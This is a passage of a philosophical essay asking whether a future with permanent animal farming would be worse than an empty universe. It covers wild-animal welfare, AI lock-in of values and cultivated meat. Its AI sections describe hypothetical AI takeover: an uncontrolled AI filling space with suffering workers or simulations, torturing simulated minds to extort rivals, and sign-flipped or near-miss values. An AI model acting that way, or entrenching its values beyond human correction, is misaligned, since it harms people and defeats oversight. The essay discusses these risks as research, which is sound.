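A violation of rights need not make the outcome worse. Nozick and others treat rights as limits on what each person may do, not as a goal of minimising violations overall. On this view, the people who run the farms act wrongly, but that does not settle whether their world is worse than an empty one. Ranking the two worlds requires the further claim that an outcome is worse the more violations of rights it contains.

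Mogensen suggests that justice may be nothing more than the absence of injustice, so that respecting a right adds nothing positive to offset violating one. An empty universe would then be as just as a universe can be, because it contains nobody to wrong. Suppose that farmed animals have exactly neutral lives and that killing each one for food violates its rights. If each human lifetime involves 6,000 killings and is worth 0.8 of a lifetime in full health, the future is worse than an empty universe once each violation is as bad as losing about four days of healthy human life. That is little weight to give a killing, but most of the animals are shrimps, and many defenders of animal rights would hesitate to grant rights to shrimps.

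Some philosophers give justice much more weight than this. John Rawls, writing about human institutions, called justice "uncompromising" and thought an injustice was tolerable only when it was needed to avoid a greater one. If no amount of welfare can outweigh an injustice, a single farm or a single wrongful conviction would make the whole future worse than one with no value, and every future with people in it will have some wrongful convictions. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of rights has to let other goods compensate for at least some violations. Mogensen notes that philosophers have written almost nothing about how to add injustices up.

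## Would a future without humans, or without conscious life, really be neutral?

Every comparison so far has given the alternative to a farming future a value of zero. That is right for a universe without conscious beings, but many disasters that people call extinction would leave some alive. Outcomes in which humans die out could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016).

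### If only humans die out

If a pandemic killed every human but spared most other species, farming would end, and wild animals would spread into the fields and multiply in the overfished seas. Whether this would be better or worse than a planet without conscious life depends on whether those animals have lives worth living.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering outweighs pleasure in nature, and the philosopher Oscar Horta and the essayist Brian Tomasik later took up the idea. A common version of the argument starts from the fact that in a stable population, each pair of parents has on average two offspring that survive to breed. As Mogensen notes, many species produce several orders of magnitude more young than this. If a fish lays 10,000 eggs, about 9,998 of the young die before they breed, many of them from hunger or predators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the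 suffering in each of these short lives exceeds the good by 0.001 units. Together the short lives add up to about −10 units, and each of the two survivors would need a lifetime worth +5 units to offset them.

The 0.001 figure is the weak point. Young that die as eggs, or before their brains can support feeling, don't suffer. Others may have a few good days and then die quickly, so even a very short life could be good on balance. We can't learn how often either happens by counting deaths, and Mogensen calls the arguments for a negative balance "far from conclusive".

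Veit and Browning (2021), in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, are more critical. They point out that Ng's 1995 paper contained no empirical data and hardly engaged with the scientists who measure animal welfare. Ng combined evolutionary biology, economics and population dynamics in a speculative model and named its conclusion the "Buddhist Premise". In 2019, he and Groff reported errors in the model that undercut this conclusion. Veit and Browning complain that other writers still rely on it, some of them to argue that destroying habitats might be good. In 2016, Ng recommended that people help farmed animals first, partly because we know less about wild ones.

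A mistake in the argument for a negative balance doesn't make the balance positive. Browning and Veit have also proposed reasons why animals might have good lives, but Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* treats these only as grounds for more empirical research. In *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* (2026), the organisation still describes its work as developing baseline knowledge of what wild animals' lives are like.

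The argument about farmed animals may not apply to wild ones. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott conjectured that animals on farms and in laboratories suffer no more than wild animals do from predators, disease, starvation and cold. Even if he is right, a wild bird can fly, forage and build a nest, while a caged hen has few comparable pleasures. The bird's life could therefore be good overall and the hen's bad overall, even if they suffer equally.

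Very small differences in the quality of wild lives can decide the comparison with a farming future. Wild vertebrates, nearly all of them fish, outnumber people by about 100,000 to one. Mogensen cites research that marine vertebrates have declined by 22% on average over the last forty years. That is an average across species, but if the total fell by the same share and the fish would recover without us, there would be about 128,000 wild vertebrates for each person alive today. The table uses Rethink Priorities' median weight for salmon, 0.056, for all of them and keeps the earlier total of −0.93 per person for people and farms.

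| Average wild welfare, as a share of the animal's range | Farming future, including wild animals | Only humans die out | No sentient life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.001 | −6.5 | −7.2 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.001 | +4.7 | +7.2 | 0 |

If wild animals' lives are even slightly bad on average, human extinction can be worse than a farming future, because it lets more wild animals live. The two outcomes are equal when the average is −0.0006. The figures are rough, but if fish recovered by only a hundredth as much, the outcomes would still be equal at an average of about −0.06. If wild lives are even slightly good, an Earth with permanent farms can be better than an empty one, because the wild animals' happiness outweighs the suffering on farms.

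*Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* argues that total utilitarians who think wild animals' lives are good should care far more about disasters that kill animals than about disasters that kill only people. If those lives are bad, the essay suggests, the main reason to want humans to survive may be that they could one day relieve that suffering. Mogensen concludes that, on the critical-level view, if the level is the same for every species, most wild animals' lives fall below it, so destroying wildlife would hardly count against humanity.

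There is a limit to how good or bad a wild Earth could be, because the brightening Sun will destroy its biosphere in roughly a billion years unless some civilisation protects it.

### If other minds take our place

If a disaster ended all sentient life on Earth but spared plants and microbes, sentience might evolve again. Vertebrates have existed for about 500 million years, so there may be time for evolution to repeat at least that part. It is much harder to say whether it would. Earth is our only example, and a biased one, because nobody would be here to ask the question if intelligence had never evolved. Forethought judges that another civilisation would more likely than not arise, but only for an easier case, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out and other animals with complex brains survive.

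A new civilisation might be no kinder than ours. Mogensen contrasts a future shaped by human values with one left to nature or to the values of a successor species, and suggests that neither alternative inspires much confidence. A successor species would have evolved in competition for food, as we did, and might also keep other animals to eat. Human extinction could then lead, much later, to another future with animal farming.

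Civilisations on other planets could also change the baseline. If their history would be the same whatever happens here, it adds the same value to both sides of the comparison and cancels out on the total view. The comparison changes if they would settle some of our potential territory only if we didn't. Let q be the share of that territory they would fill, and let V be the value of filling all of it in their way, on the scale where the best feasible future is 1. The end of sentient life on Earth then has a value of qV instead of zero.

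Suppose a farming future is worth −0.1 and others would fill half the territory, making the baseline half of V. If V is 0.2, the baseline is +0.1, so the farming future is 0.2 below the baseline but only 0.1 below zero. If V is −0.4, the baseline is −0.2, so the farming future is better than the baseline.

Nobody knows q or V, but a reasonable guess is that other civilisations are about as likely as ours to turn out well. V would then be roughly the expected value of humanity's future before we know whether it contains farms. Someone optimistic about civilisations in general should therefore place the baseline above zero, which makes a farming future compare less well, while a pessimist should place it below zero.

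### If machines take over

People who write about the dangers of AI usually treat two futures as the worst outcomes and assume that both have no value. In one, humans go extinct. In the other, some form of humanity survives, but an AI runs everything according to values that people today would find worthless. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that such futures could have negative value. They discuss suffering risks, or s-risks, in which severe suffering occurs on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite estimates that one star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could reach tens of millions of galaxies. At that scale, even if only a small fraction of lives were miserable, they would contain more suffering than all of history.

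A farming future need not be this bad. At today's rate, farms would kill about 6.5 × 10²⁰ animals, including shrimps, in a billion years. If wild vertebrates had always been as numerous as now and had lived ten years on average, about 4 × 10²² would have lived in the last 500 million years, roughly sixty times as many, even without counting invertebrates. (Tarsney and Thomas's much lower estimate, 5 × 10²⁰, implies far fewer vertebrates alive at any one time.) Permanent farming on Earth alone would therefore meet the definition only if farmed lives are much worse than past wild ones, though farming on thousands of planets would meet it far more easily.

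The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes incidental s-risks, which are side effects of pursuing some other goal, from those caused deliberately or by natural processes. Animal suffering on farms that spread across space would be incidental, since the farmers' goal is to produce meat. An AI could also cause suffering as a side effect, and Sotala and Gloor describe two main ways this could happen.

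A future without humans could still contain suffering if an AI built workers that feel pain. An AI building factories across a galaxy would need robots or software to do the work. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests it may be the simplest way to do so, and an AI with no concern for suffering might use it in its workers. These workers might have few good feelings to offset the bad ones. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that fear and anger prompt specific responses, while joy prompts play and exploration that build an individual's skills and relationships. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed, and aimed to stay in control, might have little reason to make them capable of joy.

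The other route is simulation. An AI might create detailed copies of human minds to study psychology, then destroy them. It might simulate the history of life on Earth, including the suffering of wild animals, to estimate how common other civilisations are. It might also torment simulated minds, or threaten to, in order to extort a rival that cares about suffering.

Both routes require programs that can suffer. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI that doesn't care about suffering could easily create an enormous amount of it. If suffering requires a special kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, suffering might be much rarer. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say only that some digital minds might be sentient.

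There are also reasons to expect few feelings in such a universe. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who says that human consciousness is associated with new tasks that need attention, and that a superintelligence might find almost nothing new. Tomasik rejects part of her argument but is somewhat sympathetic to her conclusion. Building factories on varied planets would take flexible intelligence, but running them might not, so an AI whose only goal was making paperclips could fill most of its territory with simple, repetitive machinery. He still expects it to use at least a few planets' worth of computing for science and strategy.

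Tomasik also compares an uncontrolled AI with one that serves human goals. His figures, which he calls "made-up", count only suffering, in arbitrary units. Negative figures are suffering caused, and positive ones are suffering prevented.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | AI that serves human goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker programs and other subprocesses | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
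| Extreme projects that humans would think crazy | −10 | – |
| Preserving or simulating wild nature | – | −3.2 |
| Simulations people want for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computers | – | −15 |
| Finding ways to enlarge the physical universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The AI that serves human goals comes out slightly worse, mainly because people might want vast numbers of conscious simulations, such as violent games whose monsters can feel. But changing the estimate for those simulations from −100 to −80 reverses the ranking. Leaving out the enlargement of the universe, which may be physically impossible, widens the gap to −110 against −158.2. Tomasik says that his analysis has huge error bars and that factors he hasn't thought of might outweigh everything on the list.

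The figures are guesses, so they can't establish which future would contain more suffering, but they do show what someone has to believe to reach each ranking. They also leave out happiness, and an AI that serves human goals would probably create far more of it than one that makes paperclips. On the total view, the second column could describe a very good future. Someone who wants only to reduce suffering can't count that happiness in the future's favour, so they have no clear reason to prefer either future. They also have good reason to doubt that the future with an uncontrolled AI should be scored as zero.

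### Almost getting human values right

In 2016, the Foundational Research Institute, where Sotala and Gloor worked, published *Suffering focused AI safety*, which already treated near misses as a separate danger from both controlled AI that goes bad and uncontrolled AI. In a near miss, the designers give an AI values that are close to human values but wrong in some important way. Such an AI might create enormous numbers of minds, which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would have no particular reason to do.

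On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes two such cases. In the first, an AI has a perfect mathematical representation of everything humans value, but an error flips its sign from plus to minus. The AI then fills the galaxies it can reach with whatever people most want to avoid. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, since error-correcting memory and independent checks could catch the mistake. In the second, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This would cause much less suffering per mind than the flipped sign, because the suffering is a side effect and not the goal.

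Concern for animals could make either case worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so if the computation needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of neurons, an AI could simulate about 28 cows with the computation needed for one human. Suppose people had persuaded the AI to care about cows, and it filled the universe with simulated cows whose minds were slightly wrong. Anyone who gives a cow more than 1/28 of a human's moral weight would think this worse than the same mistake with human minds.

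Tomasik gives a similar argument about suffering in general. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering can then remove at most that millionth. If the sign of that goal flips, the AI creates as much suffering as possible, so the teaching is harmful in expectation if the chance of a flip is more than one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and reaches no firm view on whether teaching AI to care about suffering does more harm than good. The argument also assumes that the flip is so terrible because the AI was taught to oppose suffering. A flipped AI that had learned only to value happiness would destroy happiness, but it would have no reason to create pain.

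There would be no near misses if nobody tried to give AI human values, or if everyone succeeded perfectly. The risk of a near miss is greatest somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower it depending on how far the field has come. But near misses are only one kind of risk, and Tomasik doubts that they are worse overall than complete failures. An AI that had learned most human values might avoid creating the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while one built to maximize paperclips would simulate them whenever that was useful. A near miss might also leave the AI with such a distorted concept of sentience that it created fewer sentient beings than a successful one would.

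The importance of near misses also depends on how large the loss is relative to the gain from success. Let success be worth +1, complete failure 0 and a near miss −k. Suppose more research makes complete failure 10 percentage points less likely, adding 9 points to the chance of success and 1 to the chance of a near miss. The expected value changes by 0.09 − 0.01k, so the research is worthwhile if k is less than 9. If pleasure and pain are as symmetrical as Shulman thinks, k might be about 1 even for the flipped sign. On a view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad, k could be in the thousands, and the change in expected value would be large and negative.

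Sotala and Gloor expect that research on giving AI human values will, on the whole, reduce the risk of vast suffering, since most people don't want such suffering. They also report a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, never to give an AI a complete representation of human values. An AI that lacked this information could not work out which outcomes people would consider worse than death, so an error that reversed its goals would not make it pursue those outcomes.

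Their own example of a near miss involves no such technical error. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from history might put such concerns ahead of preventing pain. If it learned from present behaviour, it might conclude that people care more about cheap meat than about how hens live.

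The difference between complete success and a near miss may then depend on whose values the designers were aiming for. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* has a separate category for an uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows society's existing flawed values, and warns that such an AI could make present moral blind spots permanent. An AI that kept factory farms running forever because its makers approved of them would be a technical success, but it would still have created a farming future.

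### The sign of each outcome

| Outcome | Sign | What the sign depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only humans die out | Unknown | Whether wild lives are worth living, and what any successor species does |
| All sentient life on Earth ends | Zero, if nobody takes our place | Whether sentience evolves again, and how other civilisations would use the space |
| Unconscious machines run the universe | Zero, if they simulate no feeling minds and displace nobody | What consciousness requires, and who would otherwise have used the space |
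| Machines use workers or simulations that can feel | Negative, if suffering outweighs any happiness | Whether pain is useful to the machines, and whether joy is too |
| An AI nearly shares human values | Anywhere from positive to extremely negative | Which value is wrong, and how much weight suffering gets |

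## Would animal farming last, and how much of the future would it fill?

If factory farms closed in two hundred years and civilisation continued for another million years, the farms would be a brief and shameful part of a history that could still be very good. On the total view, farming can make the future worse than nothing only if it lasts and uses enough of civilisation's resources that the suffering it causes outweighs the good people do with the rest.

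### How values could become permanent

Until now, every institution has depended on people, who die, change their minds and interpret the same rules differently. Even an unusually stable institution, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year, would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk of collapse could be no higher than about seven in ten million.

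Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could reduce the risk that far. AGI is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task at least as well as people can. An institution built on AGI would need a lasting record of its values, and a written constitution would be a poor record because later readers can disagree about what it means. The founders could instead store digital minds that understand what they wanted, and the institution could consult those minds whenever a new case comes up.

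Digital records can survive almost indefinitely. Suppose ten sites each hold a copy, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption in any year. The chance that all ten copies are corrupted in the same year is 10⁻²⁰. If the sites repair damaged copies annually, the chance of losing the record within a trillion years is about one in a hundred million.

The institution also needs staff who will carry out its values. People who inherit a constitution may not believe in it, but an institution staffed by AI can compare each system with the stored originals and replace any whose values have changed. And if AI systems do the policing and fighting, there is no human army to mutiny. Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for millions of years,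 perhaps trillions. They argue only that this is possible, and leave open whether anyone would do it and which values they would choose.

Values could also become permanent without a founding agreement. Developers already train goals and habits into AI systems, and those systems may one day design their own successors. A system with a goal has a reason to pass it on, since a successor with other goals would be less likely to achieve it. *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, from the animal advocacy group Anima International, describes a future in which each generation of AI reflects the character of the one that built it. The group thinks the moment when people drop out of this process may be the last chance to influence how animals fare in the far future.

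AI developers have given animals little place in the values they aim for. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, cites a review of about 70 AI ethics guidelines and policy documents, only two of which explicitly mentioned animal welfare. The AI company Anthropic has since added a reference to animal welfare in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Singer, Ziesche and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment* that systems trained to follow human intentions, preferences or values, with little regard for animals, pose both immediate and long-term risks to animals.

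MacAskill (2025) discusses two further routes in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, another essay in his *Better Futures* series. One is extreme concentration of power. AI could let a dictator rule without soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and life extension or digital copying could keep the same person in charge indefinitely. The fate of animals would then depend on the opinions of very few people. That makes the result harder to predict, because a ruler could close every animal farm on Earth or protect them all.

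The other way animal farming could last is through early claims on space. If a settled star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets there first can keep it, and the first division of the stars may be permanent. Farming would then survive wherever the owners wanted it, even if most of civilisation had given it up.

Animal farming could become permanent without anyone wanting animals to suffer. A constitution might guarantee property rights, religious freedom or the right to eat traditional food, and farms would continue under its protection. Permanent indifference to animals would give farms no such protection. An indifferent civilisation would keep its farms while people wanted their products and drop them when something better came along. Farming could therefore end even if today's values were locked in.

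### Doubts about permanence

The calculation with ten copies assumes that they fail independently. Extra copies protect against fires and cosmic rays, but any design mistake the founders made in the original would be in every copy, and an attacker who learned to corrupt one could corrupt them all.

An institution also has to apply old values to situations its founders never imagined. It is unclear how a rule that protects livestock farming would apply to animals grown without brains, or to a population that has moved into computers and no longer eats. The stored minds could decide, but their answer after a thousand years of argument might differ from the one they would have given on the first day. The minds' values could change if the founders let them learn, but an institution whose minds can't learn might handle new problems badly and lose power to a rival that adapts.

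Distance makes central control harder. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so no government could supervise distant settlements as governments ordinarily do. Each settlement could have its own copy of the institution, but every copy would have to keep to its original goals without outside help.

The history of slavery also suggests that an entrenched and profitable practice can end. *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, an online essay on the future of factory farming, draws on MacAskill's account of abolition in *What We Owe the Future*. The slave industry was profitable and growing when Britain abolished it, and the government paid slave owners compensation equal to about 40% of the treasury's annual expenditure. MacAskill argues that abolition depended on moral campaigners and was never inevitable. That gives today's campaigners some hope, but it also means factory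 farming could last if they fail.

These objections make exact preservation over trillions of years look doubtful, but they are much weaker evidence that farming will disappear. A civilisation whose values keep changing could abolish farms, bring them back for a new purpose and abolish them again. The total suffering over a million years would then depend on how long the farms operated altogether.

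### Why farming might end

Growing a whole animal is a wasteful way to produce meat, because the animal spends energy on moving, keeping warm and building bones and organs that few people eat. Cultivated meat, which manufacturers grow from animal cells, could avoid much of that waste. It could also avoid disease outbreaks, antibiotics and slaughterhouses, so producers might prefer it even if their customers didn't care how their meat was made.

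AI could speed up research on cultivated meat. It might predict how cells will behave in larger tanks, suggest cheaper nutrients and reduce the number of failed experiments. Many people expect that if AI eventually does all the research and construction, cultivated meat will become so good and cheap that raising animals for food will make no commercial sense.

Michael Dickens, who wrote several posts on AI and animals in March 2026, thinks even this picture is too conventional. In his view, either AI progress slows down or superintelligent AI makes the future radically strange, with digital minds, molecular manufacturing and self-replicating space probes. He finds it implausible that AI would transform the world while factory farming persisted. Even if AI did no more than match the most capable 1% of people, he expects that nearly everyone would lose their jobs, because employers could run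 unlimited cheap copies of it. Forecasts about farm lobbies and food regulators depend on those institutions surviving such changes.

The commentator Matt Reardon makes the related argument that a civilisation able to settle other stars can use their matter and energy in far more rewarding ways than reshaping planets for meat-eating humans whom nobody on Earth will ever meet. A company that wants to mine Venus, for example, could make the planet habitable for human workers or send robots that tolerate the heat. The robots would be cheaper and would create no demand for meat.

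What counts as rewarding depends on whose standards are used. If AI does what people want, and people want beef from a cow, an efficient system will supply it. A strange future can still contain farms if someone powerful wants them, though Dickens is right that superhuman research is unlikely to coexist with otherwise unchanged food regulation. In his other scenario, where AI progress slows, farms continue for ordinary reasons.

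### What could keep farms open

*Intergalactic Torture Chambers* reports that most people in the United States and Britain say they would try cultivated meat, but only about 13% say they would prefer it to conventional meat. Hardly anyone has tasted cultivated meat, however, and the essay notes that people often distrust a technology until it exists, and that few saw much use for computers before they had one.

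A lower price may not be enough to change habits if everyone becomes very rich. Suppose a year's supply of conventional meat costs $10.25 and the cultivated version costs $10. A poor family might care about the difference, but a millionaire wouldn't notice it and would buy whichever they liked better. Wealth could therefore make cultivated meat affordable while removing the main reason to switch to it. It could also make good treatment affordable. If giving every hen space, shade and medical care cost almost nothing, farming might survive but give animals lives worth living. That would not be a farming future in the sense used here.

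The argument from waste is also weaker for some species. A chicken needs about 1.7 to 2 kilograms of feed for each kilogram it gains, and some farmed fish need close to one. Cultivated beef has far more room to undercut farmed beef on price than cultivated shrimp has to undercut farmed shrimp. Cheap cultivated meat would also leave other reasons to farm animals, including silk, skins, research, the pet trade, and organs for transplant into people, for which biotechnology companies are modifying pigs.

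Some governments have already acted to protect conventional meat. By the end of March 2026, Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska had banned cultivated meat, and Indiana, Texas and South Dakota had passed temporary bans. Italy and Hungary also have bans. A ban across the European Union would normally need the votes of 55% of member states with 65% of the population. Opponents of cultivated meat can more easily block measures in its favour, since that takes only four states with over 35% of the population.

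In a March 2026 debate, Hannah McKay listed what would have to go right for AGI to "solve" cultivated meat. Someone has to direct AI at the problem, researchers have to finish the science, and companies have to build the factories. McKay cites an estimate that producing 0.3% of the meat projected for 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the drug industry's current capacity for growing cells. Regulators then have to approve the products country by country, politicians have to repeal bans on them, and shoppers have to accept them.

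She illustrated the problem with invented probabilities: 95% for the science, 85% for manufacturing, 50% for faster regulation, 40% for weaker political opposition and 70% for consumer acceptance. Each looks reasonable alone, but if they are independent, the chance of all five is about 11%.

The barriers are probably not independent, as McKay acknowledges. Scientific progress makes manufacturing easier, and successful manufacturing could provoke farmers into demanding more bans. In *AI and Cultivated Meat*, a Rethink Priorities report on the industry's near-term prospects, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) expect that if AI tools fulfil their potential, institutions and consumers will hold the industry back more than research will.

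Some of these barriers are already lower. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem*, another contribution to the March debate, treats adoption as the key question and points out that two billion people may need assurance that cultivated meat is halal. In May 2025, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, approved eating it under certain conditions.

If the whole chain fails to come together in one decade, it can still do so in a later one. If the chance of that is 11% in each decade, farming has a 79% chance of surviving 20 years but only a 10% chance of surviving 200. The date of any lock-in therefore matters a lot, because farms will probably still be open if values become permanent within 20 years, but will probably have closed if that takes two centuries. So someone who expects both rapid lock-in and slow changes in diet should be much more worried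 than someone who expects only one of them.

*Intergalactic Torture Chambers* estimates an 80% chance that cultivated meat arrives and a 70% chance that it then displaces factory farming, which gives a 56% chance of both. After allowing for other ways that farming could end, the paper raises its estimate to about 60%. The 70% figure matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Lowering it to 40% would reduce the chance of both from 56% to 32%.

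### The debate of March 2026

The most concentrated discussion of these questions took place during *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) on the EA Forum, a website for people in the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good. From 23 to 29 March, the forum asked readers how far they agreed that "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." The version on the ballot included the word "probably", which the organisers defined as a 70% chance. Contributors wrote 18 posts for the event.

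EA Forum readers voted on a claim about probability, and the forum displayed the final vote as a chart. In Toby Tremlett's discussion thread for the forum (Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals*), Steven Rouk saw "a bit of a majority" disagreeing. He noticed one cluster of voters who mostly disagreed and another who slightly agreed, with few who mostly agreed. The chart records the opinions of readers in one community who chose to take part, so it isn't a forecast of how likely farming is to last.

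Eckerström Liedholm estimated that if AGI goes well for humans, there is about a 30% chance that it will also go well for animals. He started from 50%, as someone with no information might, and lowered it because most of the considerations he found were discouraging. He thinks the most likely way for AGI to go well for humans is by adopting values close to those of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming. If they become permanent, concern for animals may stop growing.

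His demanding standard for success requires animals to have a meaningfully better balance of good and bad experiences than they do now, with the good exceeding the bad. Humans need only be no worse off than today. He also counts wild and simulated animals, and worries that people could spread wildlife to other planets or run vast numbers of simulations. He thinks it plausible that AGI would eventually make farming obsolete. Much of the failure he has in mind would therefore happen after farms had closed, so his 30% chance of success does not imply a 70% chance of permanent factory farms.

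Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate, put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 70%, assuming things go well for humans. He still thought this was too low, since AI researchers treat a 30% chance of disaster for humans as an emergency. If the chance that things go well for humans is also 70%, the chance that both humans and animals do well is only 49%.

Jim Buhler voted for complete disagreement because he was uncertain, not because he expected things to go badly. He thinks many considerations on each side could reverse the conclusion, that everyone is bound to miss some of them, and that judgement calls about the rest are unlikely to beat chance. He therefore declines to assume that AGI which is good for humans will be either good or bad for animals. He also questioned the baseline, because an AI that escaped human control might end animal farming by wiping out humanity. AI safety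 work therefore can't be credited with ending a practice that would have disappeared anyway.

Peter Wildeford's comment in Tremlett's thread explains part of the disagreement by separating two questions. The first is whether the things that make AI good for people also make it good for animals. Wildeford was doubtful, because AI that imitates the human values of 2025 might never arrive at better ones. The second is whether animals are likely to do well in a world where AI has gone well for people. He was more hopeful about this, since a rich society living mainly in computers or in space would have little economic use for farms. Someone could answer no to the first question and yes to the second without contradiction.

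Buhler is right to be sceptical of precise numbers, but some forecasts are still better than others. We have more reason to expect farming to decline the further a society moves from biological life on Earth, and most reason to expect it to persist if society stays much as it is. These two kinds of future differ enormously in size.

### Where 8 × 10⁴⁶ animals come from

*Intergalactic Torture Chambers* estimates how many animals farms could kill if farming spread through space. It starts with about 80 billion land animals killed on Earth each year, and takes from Toby Ord an estimate that humanity could reach between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Using the lower figure, and assuming 1,000 planets around each star and a trillion years of farming, it multiplies:

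8 × 10¹⁰ animals per planet per year × 10³ planets per star × 10²¹ stars × 10¹² years = 8 × 10⁴⁶ animals.

The arithmetic is correct. The essay allows for 1,000 planets per star because a future civilisation might build most of them. But reaching the total would require farms on every planet, at the Earth's present rate, for the whole trillion years. If one planet in a million had farms, the total would be 8 × 10⁴⁰.

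The essay introduces the figure when discussing how many farming worlds we should expect, but the multiplication contains no probabilities. An expected number must also include the chance that civilisation spreads this far and the chance that it brings farms. Suppose both happen with a probability of 1%, and farms then appear on one planet in a thousand. The expected number of farming worlds is then 8 × 10⁴¹.

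If farming on Earth alone killed 80 billion land animals a year for a billion years, the total would be 8 × 10¹⁹. Farming that spread through space could involve so many more that such futures account for almost all the farmed animals in an expected-value calculation, even if they are extremely unlikely. This is the best argument for taking those futures seriously, but they are also the ones in which farming makes the least economic sense.

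But a huge number of animals doesn't by itself make the future worse than nothing. If every planet is a copy of the Earth, each also has billions of people, so multiplying the Earth by 10²⁴ doesn't change the ratio of good to bad. With Rethink Priorities' median moral weights, the earlier calculation gave 1.73 units of farm suffering and 0.8 units of human welfare per person. If only some of the equally populated planets had farms, the total would be negative only if more than about 46% of them did (0.8/1.73). With moral weights based on neuron counts, the total would be positive even if every planet had farms.

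### How large a share would be too much

Planets are a crude unit, because a civilisation could devote part of each one to farming and use the rest of its resources for something quite different. Suppose farming takes a fraction f of all the resources in use, such as energy or matter. Each unit spent on farming does harm b, and each unit spent on anything else does good g. The total value per unit of resources is

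(1 − f) × g − f × b.

This is negative when f × (g + b) > g, which gives

f > g/(g + b).

If a unit of resources spent on farming does as much harm as a unit spent on anything else does good, farming must take more than half of all resources for the future to be worse than one with no value. If it does ten times as much harm (b = 10g), the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

| Harm per unit of farming, compared with the good per unit of other uses | Share of resources above which the future is worse than nothing |
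| --- | --- |
| A tenth | 91% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

The condition assumes the total view and that one unit of happiness offsets one unit of suffering. If it takes three units of happiness instead, b is multiplied by three and the 9% threshold falls to about 3%. On lexical views, a single animal whose suffering is severe enough makes the future worse than one with no value.

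Today's ratio of b to g could be high, because confinement makes it cheap to keep animals in misery. Suppose farming takes 2% of the world's economic resources. If those resources cause 1.73 units of suffering per person and the other 98% produce 0.8 units of good, each unit of resources used for farming does about 106 times as much harm as a unit used elsewhere does good. The threshold is then just under 1%, so farming's 2% puts the total below zero. Weighting animals by neuron count reduces farm suffering to about 0.017 units per person, which makes harm and good per unit of resources almost equal and raises the threshold to 49%.

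This ratio would change over time. A civilisation that learned to produce happiness more efficiently, perhaps in digital minds, would raise g. If g became 1,000 times larger and the harm from farming stayed the same, the threshold in the first case would rise from under 1% to about 90%. But if other industries came to rely on digital workers that suffer, some of the resources counted under g would also cause harm.

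The farms' share has to be measured against the resources a civilisation uses, because unused resources do no good that could offset the harm. Suppose a civilisation uses 1% of the resources it could reach for farms and 5% for good lives, and leaves the other 94% alone. With b = 10g, the farms do twice as much harm as the good lives do good. The farms take only 1% of the reachable resources, but about 17% of those used, which is well above the break-even share of 9%.

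### Would farms take up so much?

A future in which civilisation stayed on Earth and lived roughly as we do could be worse than one with no value. It would keep something like the present ratio of farmed animals to people, and whether it was worse would depend on moral weights, as the result does now. Greater wealth might worsen the balance, since people have so far tended to eat more meat as they became richer.

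Space is less suitable for farms because animals need air, water, warmth and feed, which are hard to supply where none of them exists already. One participant in Tremlett's thread argued that a settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth would have to produce food extremely efficiently, so nobody would keep a thousand cows on Mars to make cheese. Digital people would not need food. If they did nearly everything of value, and a few biological communities kept farms on some planets, f might be a tiny fraction of 1%.

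In 1974, the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed that space colonies could get much of their protein from poultry and pork. A reader of *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* pointed to current research on raising fish for the Moon and insects for astronauts. Such projects show that someone might take animals into space, but feeding a small crew is a far smaller undertaking than devoting a tenth of a galaxy's resources to livestock.

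Farming could still fill a large share of the future if computers can't have experiences, or if people wrongly come to believe that they can't. Settlers might then want to fill other planets with human bodies, and some would want familiar food. Property rights in space could have a similar effect. If a group that treasured livestock farming owned 10% of the stars and used most of that territory for it, other people turning against farming would not reduce the share of the future it filled.

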